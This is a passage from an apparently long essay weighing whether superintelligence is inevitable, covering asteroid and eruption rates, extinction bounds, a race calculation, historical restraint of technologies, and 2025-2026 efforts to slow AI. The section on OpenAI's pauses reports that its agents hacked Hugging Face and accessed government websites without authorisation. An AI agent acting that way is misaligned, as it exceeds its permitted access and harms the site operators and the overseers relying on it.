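Telescopes miss many near-Earth asteroids that are small, dark or far away, so astronomers have to estimate how many exist. *NEOMOD 3* (Nesvorný, Vokrouhlický and colleagues, 2024) does this using the Catalina Sky Survey, which detected more than 15,000 near-Earth objects between 2013 and 2022. Near-Earth objects are asteroids and comets that come within 1.3 times Earth's distance from the Sun. The team simulated many objects on each kind of orbit and calculated what share the survey would have detected. For example, if the survey would detect a quarter of the objects of some kind, and it detected 50, there are about 200.

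Telescopes also measure brightness rather than size, and a small pale asteroid can look as bright as a large dark one. The team therefore used data on how much light asteroids reflect. The data came from WISE, an infrared satellite that detected 428 near-Earth objects by their heat in 2010. They estimate that 830 near-Earth objects, give or take 60, are more than 1 km wide. Each has a chance of roughly 0.002 of hitting Earth in a million years, and 830 × 0.002 is about 1.7 impacts per million years. The team's calculation, in which the chance varies with brightness, gives 1.51 to 1.74, or one impact every 570,000 to 660,000 years on average.

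Craters are a more direct record of impacts, but a poor one. Nesvorný, Bottke and Marchi (2021), in *Dark Primitive Asteroids Account for a Large Share of K/Pg-Scale Impacts*, count only about 200 known craters. Most of these are less than 650 million years old because erosion, sediment and the movement of the Earth's crust have destroyed or buried older ones. The Chicxulub crater in Mexico, about 180 km across, is the third largest. An asteroid roughly 10 km wide made it 66 million years ago and set off the mass extinction that killed the dinosaurs. Too few craters of this size are known to estimate reliably how often such impacts happen.

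So the three researchers simulated the asteroid belt instead. They began with 42,721 known asteroids more than 5 km wide and made three copies of each, because sunlight slowly pushes an asteroid towards or away from the Sun, depending on how it spins. They followed the nearly 130,000 copies for a billion simulated years. Forty-nine hit Earth, or about 16 for each set of copies. When they chose copies that drifted towards an escape route from the belt, the rate doubled. They conclude that 16 to 32 asteroids more than 5 km wide hit Earth every billion years, and two to four more than 10 km wide.

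The higher figures look more likely, because the version with the lower rate predicts about six asteroids more than 5 km wide near Earth today, but astronomers know of 17. But if large asteroids break up when they pass close to the Sun, the impact rate could be a third to a half lower.

This table combines the two studies. The first three rows come from the survey data and the last two from the simulation of the belt.

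| Width of object | Average time between impacts |
|---|---|
| More than 10 m | about 40 years |
| More than 140 m | 19,000 to 24,000 years |
| More than 1 km | 570,000 to 660,000 years |
| More than 5 km | 30 to 60 million years |
| More than 10 km | 250 to 500 million years |

Impact rates like these depend on models that disagree, although critics of AI forecasts describe the rates as measured. Observations of fireballs suggest that 10 m objects arrive about every ten years, four times as often as in the table. For objects more than 140 m wide, *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (2025) gives one impact every 11,000 years, about twice the rate in the table. That estimate comes from a simulation of five million objects in which only three hit Earth. With four hits, the interval would have been about 8,000 years, and with two, about 17,000. These differences of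 two to four times are still smaller than the eightfold gap between the median AI expert's and the median superforecaster's estimates of the probability of extinction from AI.

The long-run rate also overstates the near-term danger, because astronomers have already found most of the large objects. NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025) lists 874 asteroids more than 1 km wide and estimates that about 50 remain to be found. At the long-run rate, the chance that an asteroid of this size hits Earth is about 1 in 6,000 per century. If none of the known ones is on course to hit Earth, the risk comes only from the undiscovered 5%, and the chance falls to about 1 in 110,000, close to the 1 in 120,000 in Toby Ord's table of risks.

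### How observation settled the case of 2024 YR4

The asteroid 2024 YR4 shows how quickly such an estimate can change. A telescope in Chile discovered it on 27 December 2024. It is about 60 m wide, large enough to devastate a city but not to threaten civilisation. On 27 January 2025, its estimated chance of hitting Earth on 22 December 2032 was 1.2%, according to the *Final Notification* (2025) from the IAWN, the international network that tracks dangerous asteroids. The estimate rose to 3.1% on 18 February and fell to 0.004% five days later.

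ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025) explains that an impact probability often climbs before it drops to zero, so the rise was not a mistake. Suppose astronomers know only that an asteroid will cross Earth's path somewhere along a line a million kilometres long, and that every point is equally likely. Earth is about 13,000 km wide, so the chance of a hit is 1.3%. Better observations shorten the line to 400,000 km. If Earth is still on it, the chance rises to more than 3%, although nothing about the asteroid has changed. Further observations usually shorten the line until Earth is no longer on it.

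The same thing then happened with the Moon. In February 2025, NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* put the chance of a lunar impact at 1.7%. Later observations raised it to 4.3%, according to Scientific American's *Notorious asteroid 2024 YR4 won't crash into the moon after all*. The asteroid had become too faint for ground telescopes, and most people expected not to see it again until 2028. But astronomers found two short periods in February 2026 when the James Webb Space Telescope could see it against stars whose positions they knew precisely.

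AAS Nova's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 Won’t Hit the Moon, New JWST Observations Show* (2026) reports that those observations cut the uncertainty in the asteroid's position from 700 to 50 milliarcseconds. The asteroid will miss the Moon by about 22,900 km, and it will not hit Earth in the next hundred years. Astronomers' estimate of the chance of disaster fell from 3.1% to zero in little more than a year. They could rule it out because they know the laws of orbital motion and needed only better measurements.

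### How often very large eruptions happen

No telescope can rule out an eruption decades ahead, so for volcanoes the long-run rate is all that anyone has. Volcanologists measure an explosive eruption by the mass it throws out:

magnitude = log₁₀(erupted mass in kilograms) − 7.

Each step up the eruption magnitude scale means ten times as much material. A super-eruption, with a magnitude of 8 or more, throws out at least a trillion tonnes.

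*The global magnitude-frequency relationship for large explosive volcanic eruptions* (Rougier, Sparks and colleagues, 2018) uses a database of 1,379 eruptions from the last 100,000 years. Many older eruptions are missing because they left no trace or nobody has found it, so a simple count would make eruptions look rarer than they are. For each size class below magnitude 7.5, the team judged by eye when the record became complete and ignored everything earlier. Most of the eruptions they kept are from the last 2,000 years. Larger eruptions are too rare for this method, so the team used the full 100,000 years and allowed for missing ones. The database has four eruptions between magnitudes 7.5 and 8.5, while the trend across other sizes suggests about twelve.

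A smooth curve fitted to eruptions of all sizes gives a return period (the average time between eruptions) of 1,200 years for magnitude 7 or more (95% interval 680 to 2,100) and 17,000 years for super-eruptions (5,200 to 48,000). A 2004 study estimated 45,000 to 714,000 years for super-eruptions, but it relied on 42 eruptions over 36 million years, long enough for erosion to remove many deposits.

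Papale (2018), in *Global time-size distribution of volcanic eruptions on Earth*, uses overlapping data but estimates much longer intervals, with one eruption every 2,800 years for the class roughly equivalent to magnitude 7 and one every 78,000 years for super-eruptions. The second figure is well outside Rougier's interval. The main difference is that Papale accepts the databases as they are, while Rougier's team assumes that large eruptions are missing. One of the team's two reasons is that the record has long gaps, but Papale weakens it by warning that eruptions occurring at random also produce long gaps. The other reason, the shortfall compared with the trend, is more persuasive, although it assumes that eruptions of all sizes follow one smooth curve.

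Papale also finds that the times between eruptions of a given size follow an exponential distribution. This means the chance of an eruption next year is the same however long ago the last one was, so no super-eruption is "overdue" and a constant hazard rate is a reasonable model for volcanoes.

Newer evidence suggests that magnitude 7 eruptions are more common than either study found. Large eruptions send sulphur into the stratosphere, and some of it settles on the ice of Greenland and Antarctica, where scientists can date it. Researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk used these sulphur peaks to estimate a rate of one eruption every 625 years, according to The National's *Volcanoes are the next big threat humanity is unprepared for* (2022). The centre's Lara Mani gives this as a one-in-six chance per century in a statement from the University of Cambridge. The estimate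 is just outside Rougier's interval, but the two methods may not count the same eruptions, because ice cores record sulphur and Rougier's scale measures mass. Eos gives a rate of one or two per thousand years, which is compatible with the ice-core estimate and with the half of Rougier's interval that has shorter gaps between eruptions.

Mani compares the risk of a giant eruption with that of a 1 km asteroid impact. On these figures, the eruption is almost a thousand times more frequent. But the last eruption of this size, at Tambora in Indonesia in 1815, did not stop technology. It killed tens of thousands of people nearby and caused food shortages in Europe and North America in 1816, the "Year without a Summer", but the Industrial Revolution continued.

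### What happened after Toba

The best evidence about larger eruptions comes from Toba, also in Indonesia, which erupted about 74,000 years ago with a magnitude of 9.1. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) finds little support for the idea that Toba nearly wiped out humanity, which some researchers have argued because genetic evidence suggests that the population was once very small. Sediments in Lake Malawi show no severe volcanic winter in East Africa. Archaeological sites in South Africa show people thriving before and after the eruption. Most species of great ape went through no population collapse at the time, although eastern chimpanzees and Sumatran orangutans may have.

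The Malawi sediments average the climate over decades, so a few terrible years followed by a quick recovery might not show up in them. Toba therefore shows that people can survive an eruption of this size, but not that it would be harmless. It also provides little evidence about how such an eruption would affect technology, because the people who lived through it were hunter-gatherers who didn't depend on power stations or imported food.

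Much larger volcanic events, called flood basalts, have covered whole regions with lava over hundreds of thousands of years. Geologists link several of them to mass extinctions. Flood basalts happen about once every 20 to 30 million years, roughly as often as 5 km asteroids hit Earth.

### What 200,000 years of survival can show

Adding up the risks from asteroids, volcanoes and exploding stars would miss any danger that nobody has thought of. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues avoid this problem by asking how long humanity has already lasted. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly chance of natural extinction was μ throughout, the chance of surviving that long was

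(1 − μ)^200,000 ≈ e^(−200,000μ).

At μ = 1 in 87,000, this is about 10%. At 1 in 14,000, it is less than one in a million. The researchers conclude that the true rate is probably below 1 in 87,000 and almost certainly below 1 in 14,000.

The 10% is the chance of surviving if the rate were 1 in 87,000, not the chance that the rate is 1 in 87,000. By Bayes's rule, someone who started out thinking that this rate and a rate close to zero were equally likely should now give the higher rate a probability of about 9%, because 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 1) is about 0.09.

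A longer record gives a tighter limit. The genus *Homo*, which includes earlier human species, is about two million years old. An extinction rate of 1 in 870,000 per year would have given it a 10% chance of lasting that long, so the researchers think the natural rate is probably lower. This assumes that early members of the genus faced at least about as much risk as people do now. That is reasonable for asteroids, since people are now far more numerous and live almost everywhere.

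The method works even if the eruption rates are wrong. If Rougier is right, about twelve super-eruptions have happened since *Homo sapiens* appeared. If each had carried an 18% chance of wiping people out, humans would have had only about a 10% chance of surviving all of them. So most super-eruptions are probably not extinction events.

Only a surviving species can look back at its history, so a long record of survival might reflect luck rather than low risk. This survivorship bias also weakened Chalmers's argument from evolution. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues test how much it matters by adding a further step, the time a species takes to become able to date fossils and ask how risky its past was.

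In their simplest model, this step happens at random, with the same chance every year. However small that chance is, the limits on the extinction rate rise by less than a factor of two. The strictest goes from about 1 in 14,000 to 1 in 12,000. The limits rise so little because humans have a long history. If species usually died out within a thousand years, the few that produced scientists would have done so unusually quickly, so their scientists would look back on a short history.

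The argument fails if science always takes the same time to develop, such as exactly 195,000 years. Every species with scientists would then have a long history, whatever the danger, so that history would be almost no evidence of how great the danger is. The researchers find this implausible. Art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago but became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago, so the timing of cultural change can vary greatly.

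They also check the result against evidence less open to the same bias. The highest extinction rate they cite for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species per year, which gives a typical species about a 1 in 560,000 chance of dying out each year. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years. Mass extinctions have happened only about once every 30 million years, even counting 13 lesser events along with the five great ones.

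**Modern fragility.** Seth Baum, who studies global catastrophes, objects that the limit leaves out how old threats would interact with the weaknesses of modern civilisation. The volcanologist Mike Cassidy says in a University of Birmingham statement that the world has over forty times as much trade as before, and that its global networks could make a large eruption more damaging. An eruption that hunter-gatherers survived could cut off food and electricity for billions of people today.

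Snyder-Beattie and colleagues accept that modern conditions can make a natural risk worse. A small impact might look like a nuclear attack and provoke retaliation, or air travel might spread a disease that once would have stayed local. But they say the limit is still useful because it shows how much of the danger must come from those conditions. Anyone who claims that a natural disease has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of ending humanity has to explain why it is now at least 14 times as dangerous as before, or 870 times on the tighter limit.

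That is a good answer about extinction, but it does not fully answer Baum's objection about the survival of technology. Early humans had no industry to lose, so their survival puts no limit on how often natural disasters could destroy industry. For this reason, the calculation below also uses a much more pessimistic rate.

### The race between superintelligence and nature

In the race between Harris's two doors, let *s* be the yearly chance that somebody builds superintelligence and *n* the yearly chance that a disaster ends technology. The natural record gives a rough value for *n*. If both chances are small and constant, then

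P(superintelligence comes first) = s / (s + n).

In any short period, the probability of each event is proportional to its rate. The chance that a given event happens first is therefore its rate divided by the sum of all the events' rates.

| Yearly chance of a disaster that ends technology | Superintelligence first if *s* = 1% | Superintelligence first if *s* = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 870,000 | 99.99% | 98.9% |
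| 1 in 14,000 | 99.3% | 58% |

The values of *s* are only examples. The lower one, 0.01% per year, reflects a quite sceptical view, since it means about a 1% chance in the next century. Anyone who thinks superintelligence is more likely than that should expect it to come before a natural disaster that ends technology, even with the figures in the second row.

The second row also largely answers Baum. A chance of 1 in 14,000 per year is higher than Rougier's central estimate for all super-eruptions, one every 17,000 years, so it is more pessimistic than assuming that every super-eruption would permanently end technology. If super-eruptions happened every 5,200 years, the shortest interval Rougier's team considers plausible, and each one ended technology, superintelligence would still have a 98% chance of coming first if *s* is 1%, but only a 34% chance if *s* is 0.01%. Fragility could therefore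 determine which comes first only if superintelligence is very unlikely in any given year.

Natural disasters therefore matter little to the inevitability claim unless *s* is tiny. This supports Harris's point that people should not count on an asteroid to save them from superintelligence. But the calculation assumes that *s* is above zero, which sceptics about feasibility dispute, and that it stays constant rather than falling towards zero.

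These rates also exclude disasters that people cause. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war between one in three and even. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues note that if only one nuclear war in a thousand caused extinction, the risk of extinction that year was more than four times their most cautious limit for all natural causes. They conclude that people are probably a greater danger to themselves than nature, though they admit that this conclusion relies far more on speculation. Of the disasters Harris named, nuclear war is therefore a more serious obstacle to superintelligence than an asteroid.

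### Extinction, lost technology and delay

A disaster would stop superintelligence for good only if it drove humans extinct or if the survivors never rebuilt an industrial society. A temporary collapse would only delay it.

Suppose that technology recovers after a fraction *r* of disasters and the race then starts again. Ignoring any further disasters during the recovery, the chance that superintelligence eventually comes is

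s / (s + n(1 − r)).

With the most pessimistic values in the table, where *s* is 0.01% and *n* is 1 in 14,000, the chance of superintelligence is 58%. If nine in ten disasters are followed by recovery, the chance rises to 93%.

Nobody has measured *r*, because no global industrial society has ever collapsed. In 2020 the researcher Luisa Rodriguez judged from plausible hypothetical scenarios that even a catastrophe that killed 90% of people, damaged infrastructure and disrupted the climate would be very unlikely to lead directly to extinction. It would leave hundreds of millions of survivors, some with useful skills, along with libraries and stocks of tools, but rebuilding a chip industry would be harder for them than surviving.

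People have already burned much of the coal and oil that was easiest to reach, so survivors of a disaster would have to industrialise again without it. The scientist Lewis Dartnell thinks this might be possible using charcoal, water power and other renewable sources, but much harder than the first time. Survivors would have the advantage of knowing that engines, electricity and computers are possible, which their ancestors did not.

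Even a very slow recovery would hardly change whether superintelligence eventually arrives. The first time, getting from farming to industry took about 10,000 years. If it took that long again, neither people now alive nor the next several hundred generations would see superintelligence. But that delay is short compared with the 870,000 years or more that probably separate natural extinction events.

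Smaller disasters can already interrupt the supply of chips that AI depends on. In April 2024 a magnitude 7.4 earthquake struck Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's most advanced chips. TSMC evacuated some of its factories but had most of its equipment running again within a day. That September, floods from Hurricane Helene closed the mines at Spruce Pine, North Carolina, a leading source of the very pure quartz that manufacturers need to make silicon for chips. The mines resumed production within weeks.

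A disaster in a worse location could do more damage without being especially large. Mani has warned that even a moderate eruption of the Tatun volcanoes, on the edge of Taipei, could disrupt Taiwan's chip exports. If an eruption closed factories for a long time, companies would have to build replacements elsewhere, which would take years. That delay could matter a great deal to a forecast of superintelligence by 2030, but very little to a claim that it will arrive eventually.

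## Technologies that people held back, and attempts to hold back AI

Whether superintelligence is inevitable depends mainly on what people choose to do, because natural disasters are too rare to matter much. Harris expects nobody to refuse superintelligence, while Chalmers thought the most likely obstacles were that people would not want to build it or would actively prevent it. People have turned down valuable technologies before, and those cases are some evidence about who is right.

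*Let’s think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) lists valuable technologies that caution or ethics had already slowed, including nuclear energy, fracking, genetically modified food, geoengineering and human cloning. Grace was replying to the many people who worried about AI but dismissed slowing it down as futile and extreme. She says US regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacteria were killing 500,000 people a year. People can be slow to develop a technology even when nobody objects to it. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. Grace guesses that the economic forces behind technology are "feebler than commonly thought".

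Grace's list shows that people do sometimes hold back valuable technologies, but not how often, because she didn't count the ones that went ahead. It also mixes technologies that people stopped with ones they only slowed. She thinks people are too quick to dismiss a delay as worthless because it can't last forever, and she is right that a delay of decades would matter a great deal to anyone alive today. But superintelligence could still be inevitable even if people delay it.

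### Cloning, supersonic airliners, nuclear power and mirror bacteria

Human reproductive cloning is the closest people have come to stopping a technology. In February 1997, scientists in Scotland announced that they had cloned Dolly the sheep from an adult cell. Britain outlawed the cloning of people in 2001, many other countries did the same, and in 2005 the United Nations General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration against it. The United States never passed a federal ban, yet nobody anywhere has shown evidence of a cloned baby. The main reason seems to be taboo, helped by laws and by weak demand, since most infertile couples have other ways to have children. Cloning is also still dangerous, and researchers in Shanghai who cloned monkeys in 2018 implanted 79 embryos to get two live births.

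But thirty years is a short record. If the chance of somebody cloning a baby were 2.3% per year, there would still be a 50% chance of seeing none in that time. The related taboo against editing babies' genes has already failed once. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, and a court sent him to prison the following year. Society can survive one violation of that rule and punish the offender, but it might not recover from one violation of a rule against superintelligence.

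Supersonic airliners failed mainly because of cost, and the law made the cost harder to recover. The US Congress stopped funding Boeing's design in 1971, and in 1973 regulators banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over American land because of the noise. Britain and France put Concorde into service in 1976. It burned a lot of fuel and could use its speed on few routes, so only their two national airlines bought it. They retired it in 2003, three years after a crash near Paris killed 113 people, and no airliner has carried passengers faster than sound since. But this looks like a long delay rather than a permanent end, because engineers still know how to build one and in June 2025 President Trump ordered regulators to lift the overland ban.

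The spread of nuclear power slowed but did not stop. Nuclear power supplied about 17% of the world's electricity in the mid-1990s and supplies about 9% now. Accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986 turned many people against it, and Germany closed its last reactors in 2023. Cost mattered at least as much as fear, though the two are hard to separate because stricter safety rules made reactors slower and more expensive to build. France still gets most of its electricity from reactors, and China is building more of them than any other country. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy electricity for its data centres from a reactor at Three Mile Island that the reactor's owner had closed in 2019 because it was losing money.

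Mirror bacteria are the closest parallel to superintelligence, because scientists objected before anyone could make them. A mirror bacterium would consist of mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life, so immune systems might fail to recognise it. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that such bacteria could cause deadly infections in people, animals and plants. They advised against creating them without strong evidence of safety. Some of them had been working towards mirror cells and stopped. The scientists thought making one would take at least another decade, so it is too early to say whether the restraint will last. Holding back also meant giving up fairly little, because drug makers can use mirror-image molecules without making a living cell.

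AI is much harder to hold back than any of these technologies. Few people want clones, Concorde struggled to make money, and no industry depends on mirror bacteria. But Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) estimates that about 40% of the US stock market is now tied to expectations about AI. The earlier cases show that people don't always build whatever is possible and valuable, but they give much less reason to expect restraint when the rewards are this large.

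### Nuclear weapons as the counterexample

Muehlhauser cited the development of more powerful nuclear weapons as evidence that prevention fails, and the history supports him. In October 1949 a committee of scientists chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer advised the US government not to develop the hydrogen bomb. President Truman ordered work to continue three months later, largely because the Soviet Union had just tested its first atomic bomb. The United States exploded a hydrogen device in 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a comparable design in 1955. The world's stockpile reached about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s.

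Governments failed to prevent the invention of nuclear weapons, but they later had considerable success in limiting how many countries got them and how many weapons those countries kept. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. The global stockpile has fallen by more than 80% from its peak, to about 12,000 warheads. Treaties, inspections and security guarantees all helped.

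For superintelligence, the failure matters more than the success, because the inevitability claim is about whether anyone builds the first one. But the technologies differ, because a country with more bombs than its rival was usually confident that its own bombs would not harm it. Grace argues that people have no economic incentive to build a machine that is likely to destroy them, although they could still build one by mistake.

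An imperfect ban could also make superintelligence much less likely within a century without making it impossible. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a treaty cut the yearly chance of someone building it from 1% to 0.2%. The chance within a century would fall from 63% to 18%, but the chance within a thousand years would still be 86%.

### The competition argument

People who expect any ban to fail usually point to competition. In *Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vinge (1993) gave an early and very strong version of this argument. He used "singularity" to mean the creation of intelligence greater than human, and wrote that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will". He thought progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and was in deadly fear of it, because each advance in automation brings such an economic,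 military or even artistic advantage that forbidding it only ensures that somebody else gets it first.

Vinge's argument requires the advantage to outweigh the danger in the eyes of whoever is deciding. Grace makes this precise with a simple game. Two sides each own 10 units of wealth, and building the weapon or machine costs 1 unit. A side that builds alone takes everything the other side has. Grace then adds a chance *p* that if anyone builds, both sides lose everything. She works through the cases where *p* is 0%, 50% and 100%, and her rules give these average payoffs for any *p*:

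| | The other side holds back | The other side builds |
|---|---|---|
| You build | 9 − 20*p* | −1 − 10*p* |
| You hold back | 0 | −10 |

If *p* is below 45%, each side does better by building, whatever the other side does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off than if they had held back. If *p* is between 45% and 90%, each side does best by copying the other. Above 90%, neither side should build, even if the other does.

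The numbers are invented, and Grace points out that human extinction is far worse than ten times the cost of building AI. If extinction counts as a loss of 100 units instead of 10, building alone becomes worse than holding back once *p* is above about 8%. But if the other side is building, joining in is still the better choice until *p* reaches 90%. So treating extinction as a larger loss makes mutual restraint easier to keep once it exists, but doesn't give either side a reason to stop first.

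The game also explains how a company can warn about AI while building it. In the first version, a side that puts the danger at 10% will always build. A rival that puts it at 60% would prefer that nobody built, but will build if the first side does, because an average loss of 7 is better than a certain loss of 10.

Agreements can change these payoffs, which Vinge treats as fixed. At *p* = 10%, building alone gains 7 units, so a penalty of more than 7 would remove the temptation to build while the other side holds back. In the middle range no penalty is necessary, and each side only needs to be able to check that the other has stopped. Amodei doubts that anyone could enforce such an agreement on authoritarian countries. Grace replies that if only fear of China keeps the United States from restraining itself, then China is in an excellent position to propose that both slow down, because it could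 expect the United States to accept.

Grace's more elaborate model suggests that racing can be a mistake even without an agreement. In one scenario, the opponent puts everything into speed, an unsafe AI has a 7% chance of causing doom, and half of one side's safety work also benefits the other. The best policy is then to work only on safety and let the opponent win, because that safety work makes the opponent's victory less dangerous. She says the model is probably not very good and that the answer changes with its assumptions. It gives reason to doubt that competition always favours speed, but it can't be used to decide what any real company should do.

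### Does technology follow its own course?

Vinge's view is a form of technological determinism. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) describes the strong version as the view that technology develops by its own logic and dictates how society changes. The weak version accepts that society also influences technology, but still gives technical momentum the larger role.

Jedlička rejects both, though he grants that determinists are right to emphasise the hard physical limits that any future AI will face. He cites the historian Alex Roland, who says that a new technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. People have a choice both when they invent something and when they adopt it. Jedlička mainly criticises scenarios in which AI gradually takes over the economy, culture and government while people do little to resist. He thinks these are unrealistic because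 disruptive technologies have repeatedly provoked organised resistance.

His examples are better evidence that people shape technologies than that they prevent them. In 1846 the British Parliament settled a dispute over the width of railway tracks, but Britain was going to have railways whatever it decided. The Luddites, English textile workers who smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, had little lasting effect on the spread of looms. A determinist could accept both cases and answer that societies that refuse a powerful technology eventually lose ground to competitors that adopt it. This explains the spread of looms and guns well, but it is a weaker account of human cloning, which hardly any country has pursued even though Grace thinks it would make countries more competitive.

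Jedlička adds that a prediction can change what it predicts. Even a sound bank fails if its customers expect it to and withdraw their money. Belief that superintelligence is inevitable can likewise help bring it about, since in Grace's middle range the reason to build it is the expectation that others will. But the belief can also make superintelligence less likely. Jedlička uses "social singularity" for a sudden break in society caused by the expectation of superintelligent AI rather than by its arrival. Such a break might redirect or even prevent the technology. He doesn't estimate how likely this is, and he warns that a failed revolt could strengthen the companies it opposed.

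### What people have tried with AI

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published a call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The signatories want the prohibition to last until scientists broadly agree that development will be safe and controllable, and the public strongly supports it. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) counted more than 700 signatories on the first day, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Prince Harry. The Center for AI Safety later counted over 50,000.

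*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), a press release for the statement, reports a US poll in which 64% of people said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, said that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". That figure seems to include everyone who did not support the current lack of regulation, so the 64% is a better measure. No government has adopted the prohibition the statement called for.

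According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promised in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It dropped that promise on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that one executive said it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

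Anthropic (2026) explained more fully that tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had moved slowly, and the company might be unable to meet the highest safety requirements by itself. As an example, it cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The change removed a promise that might have slowed development. This is good evidence for the competition argument, because even a company that had volunteered to stop withdrew its promise.

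By the summer, AI companies and their employees were asking for help to slow down together. In June, Anthropic proposed a global system for suspending frontier development, on condition that no competitor used the pause to get ahead (The Star, *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers*, 2026). In July, more than 1,100 employees of the leading companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to support international work on the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Fortune, 2026). They asked for a way to slow down if necessary, which is a much smaller request than a prohibition.

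OpenAI paused some of its work on its own after its agents hacked Hugging Face. In August 2026, it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had stopped reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. It also required new monitoring, which adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

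A second pause followed in September, after OpenAI disclosed that agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without authorisation. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the company also delayed GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" on safety. Training resumed in October without internet access, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

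These pauses slowed development only slightly. On METR's measure, two weeks is about a tenth of the time it takes for the length of tasks AI can complete to double. The pauses resemble the one that biologists agreed to in 1974 on some experiments that combined DNA from different species. The biologists met at Asilomar in California the next year, drew up safety rules and went back to work. OpenAI's pauses refute the most extreme version of the competition argument, that no company can ever stop by itself, but a company gives up far less by stopping for weeks than by stopping for years. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) said of OpenAI and Anthropic in August that "neither is stopping".

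Opponents outside the companies have tried to hold back AI through lawsuits and local votes. Claims Journal reports that on 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division under California's laws against unfair business practices, seeking to block further development of the most advanced models. The suit has not stopped any development so far. On 3 November, voters in ten US states decided 41 local measures on data centres, and Political Wire reports that they sided against the data centres in nearly all of them. This can slow construction in those places, but companies can build elsewhere. Capital B reports that opponents were worried about electricity bills, water and air pollution, so the votes are weak evidence of how people would vote on superintelligence.

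The US government has restricted AI more forcefully, but only in China. Under a rule that took effect on 19 November, data centres need a licence to use advanced American chips if they supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The Business Times reports that the Chinese company Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely. That would be a much larger slowdown than OpenAI's pauses. But the rule is meant to keep American companies ahead, and it leaves them free to continue. It does show that governments can slow AI by controlling chips, and an international agreement would probably have to control them too.

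Such an agreement would need China's consent, and there is a little evidence that its leaders take the danger seriously. In November an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. The essay did not slow anything, but Vinge's argument is weaker if both sides think the danger is high. Americans who expect China to race regardless should give the warning some weight.

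Company leaders now talk about the pace of AI as something people can choose. Altman said in 2019 that technology happens because it is possible, but in July 2026 he told reporters that slowing AI as models become more capable "is in everyone's interest". *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that he discussed a voluntary pause with rival companies in September. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark wants the option to "put your foot on the brake". Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, went further and said that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race."

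The executives mostly want to control the pace of development, but opponents of superintelligence think there are other options. The historian Yuval Noah Harari calls superintelligence "completely unnecessary", because people could get the benefits they want from AI tools that they can control. The computer scientist Stuart Russell says the proposed prohibition is hardly a ban in the usual sense, since it would only require adequate safety measures first. Controlling the pace or forgoing superintelligence would require the main developers to act together, and The Decoder notes in its account of the July letter that the tools to coordinate them do not yet exist.

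## Trends and forecasts on when superintelligence might arrive

How long governments and companies have to agree on a slower pace depends on when superintelligence could arrive. Forecasters either extend a measured trend or ask informed people for dates, and both methods have produced some forecasts that were much too early and others that were much too late. The ultraintelligent machine that I. J. Good expected by 2000 did not arrive, while AI has recently solved mathematical problems decades earlier than most researchers expected.

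### Kurzweil, Modis and the shape of the curve

To extrapolate a trend, a forecaster plots some quantity over time, fits a curve to the points and reads off later values. If the quantity doubles every *T* months, it reaches a target after

*T* × log₂(target ÷ present value) months.

A forecast that extends a trend will be wrong if the trend changes, and it is of little use if it tracks a quantity other than the one people care about. In 1904, for example, the historian Henry Adams generalized the doubling rate of coal extraction into a law of acceleration, which he later applied to thought. *Making AI Inevitable* quotes his prediction that by 2025 at the latest, progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity".

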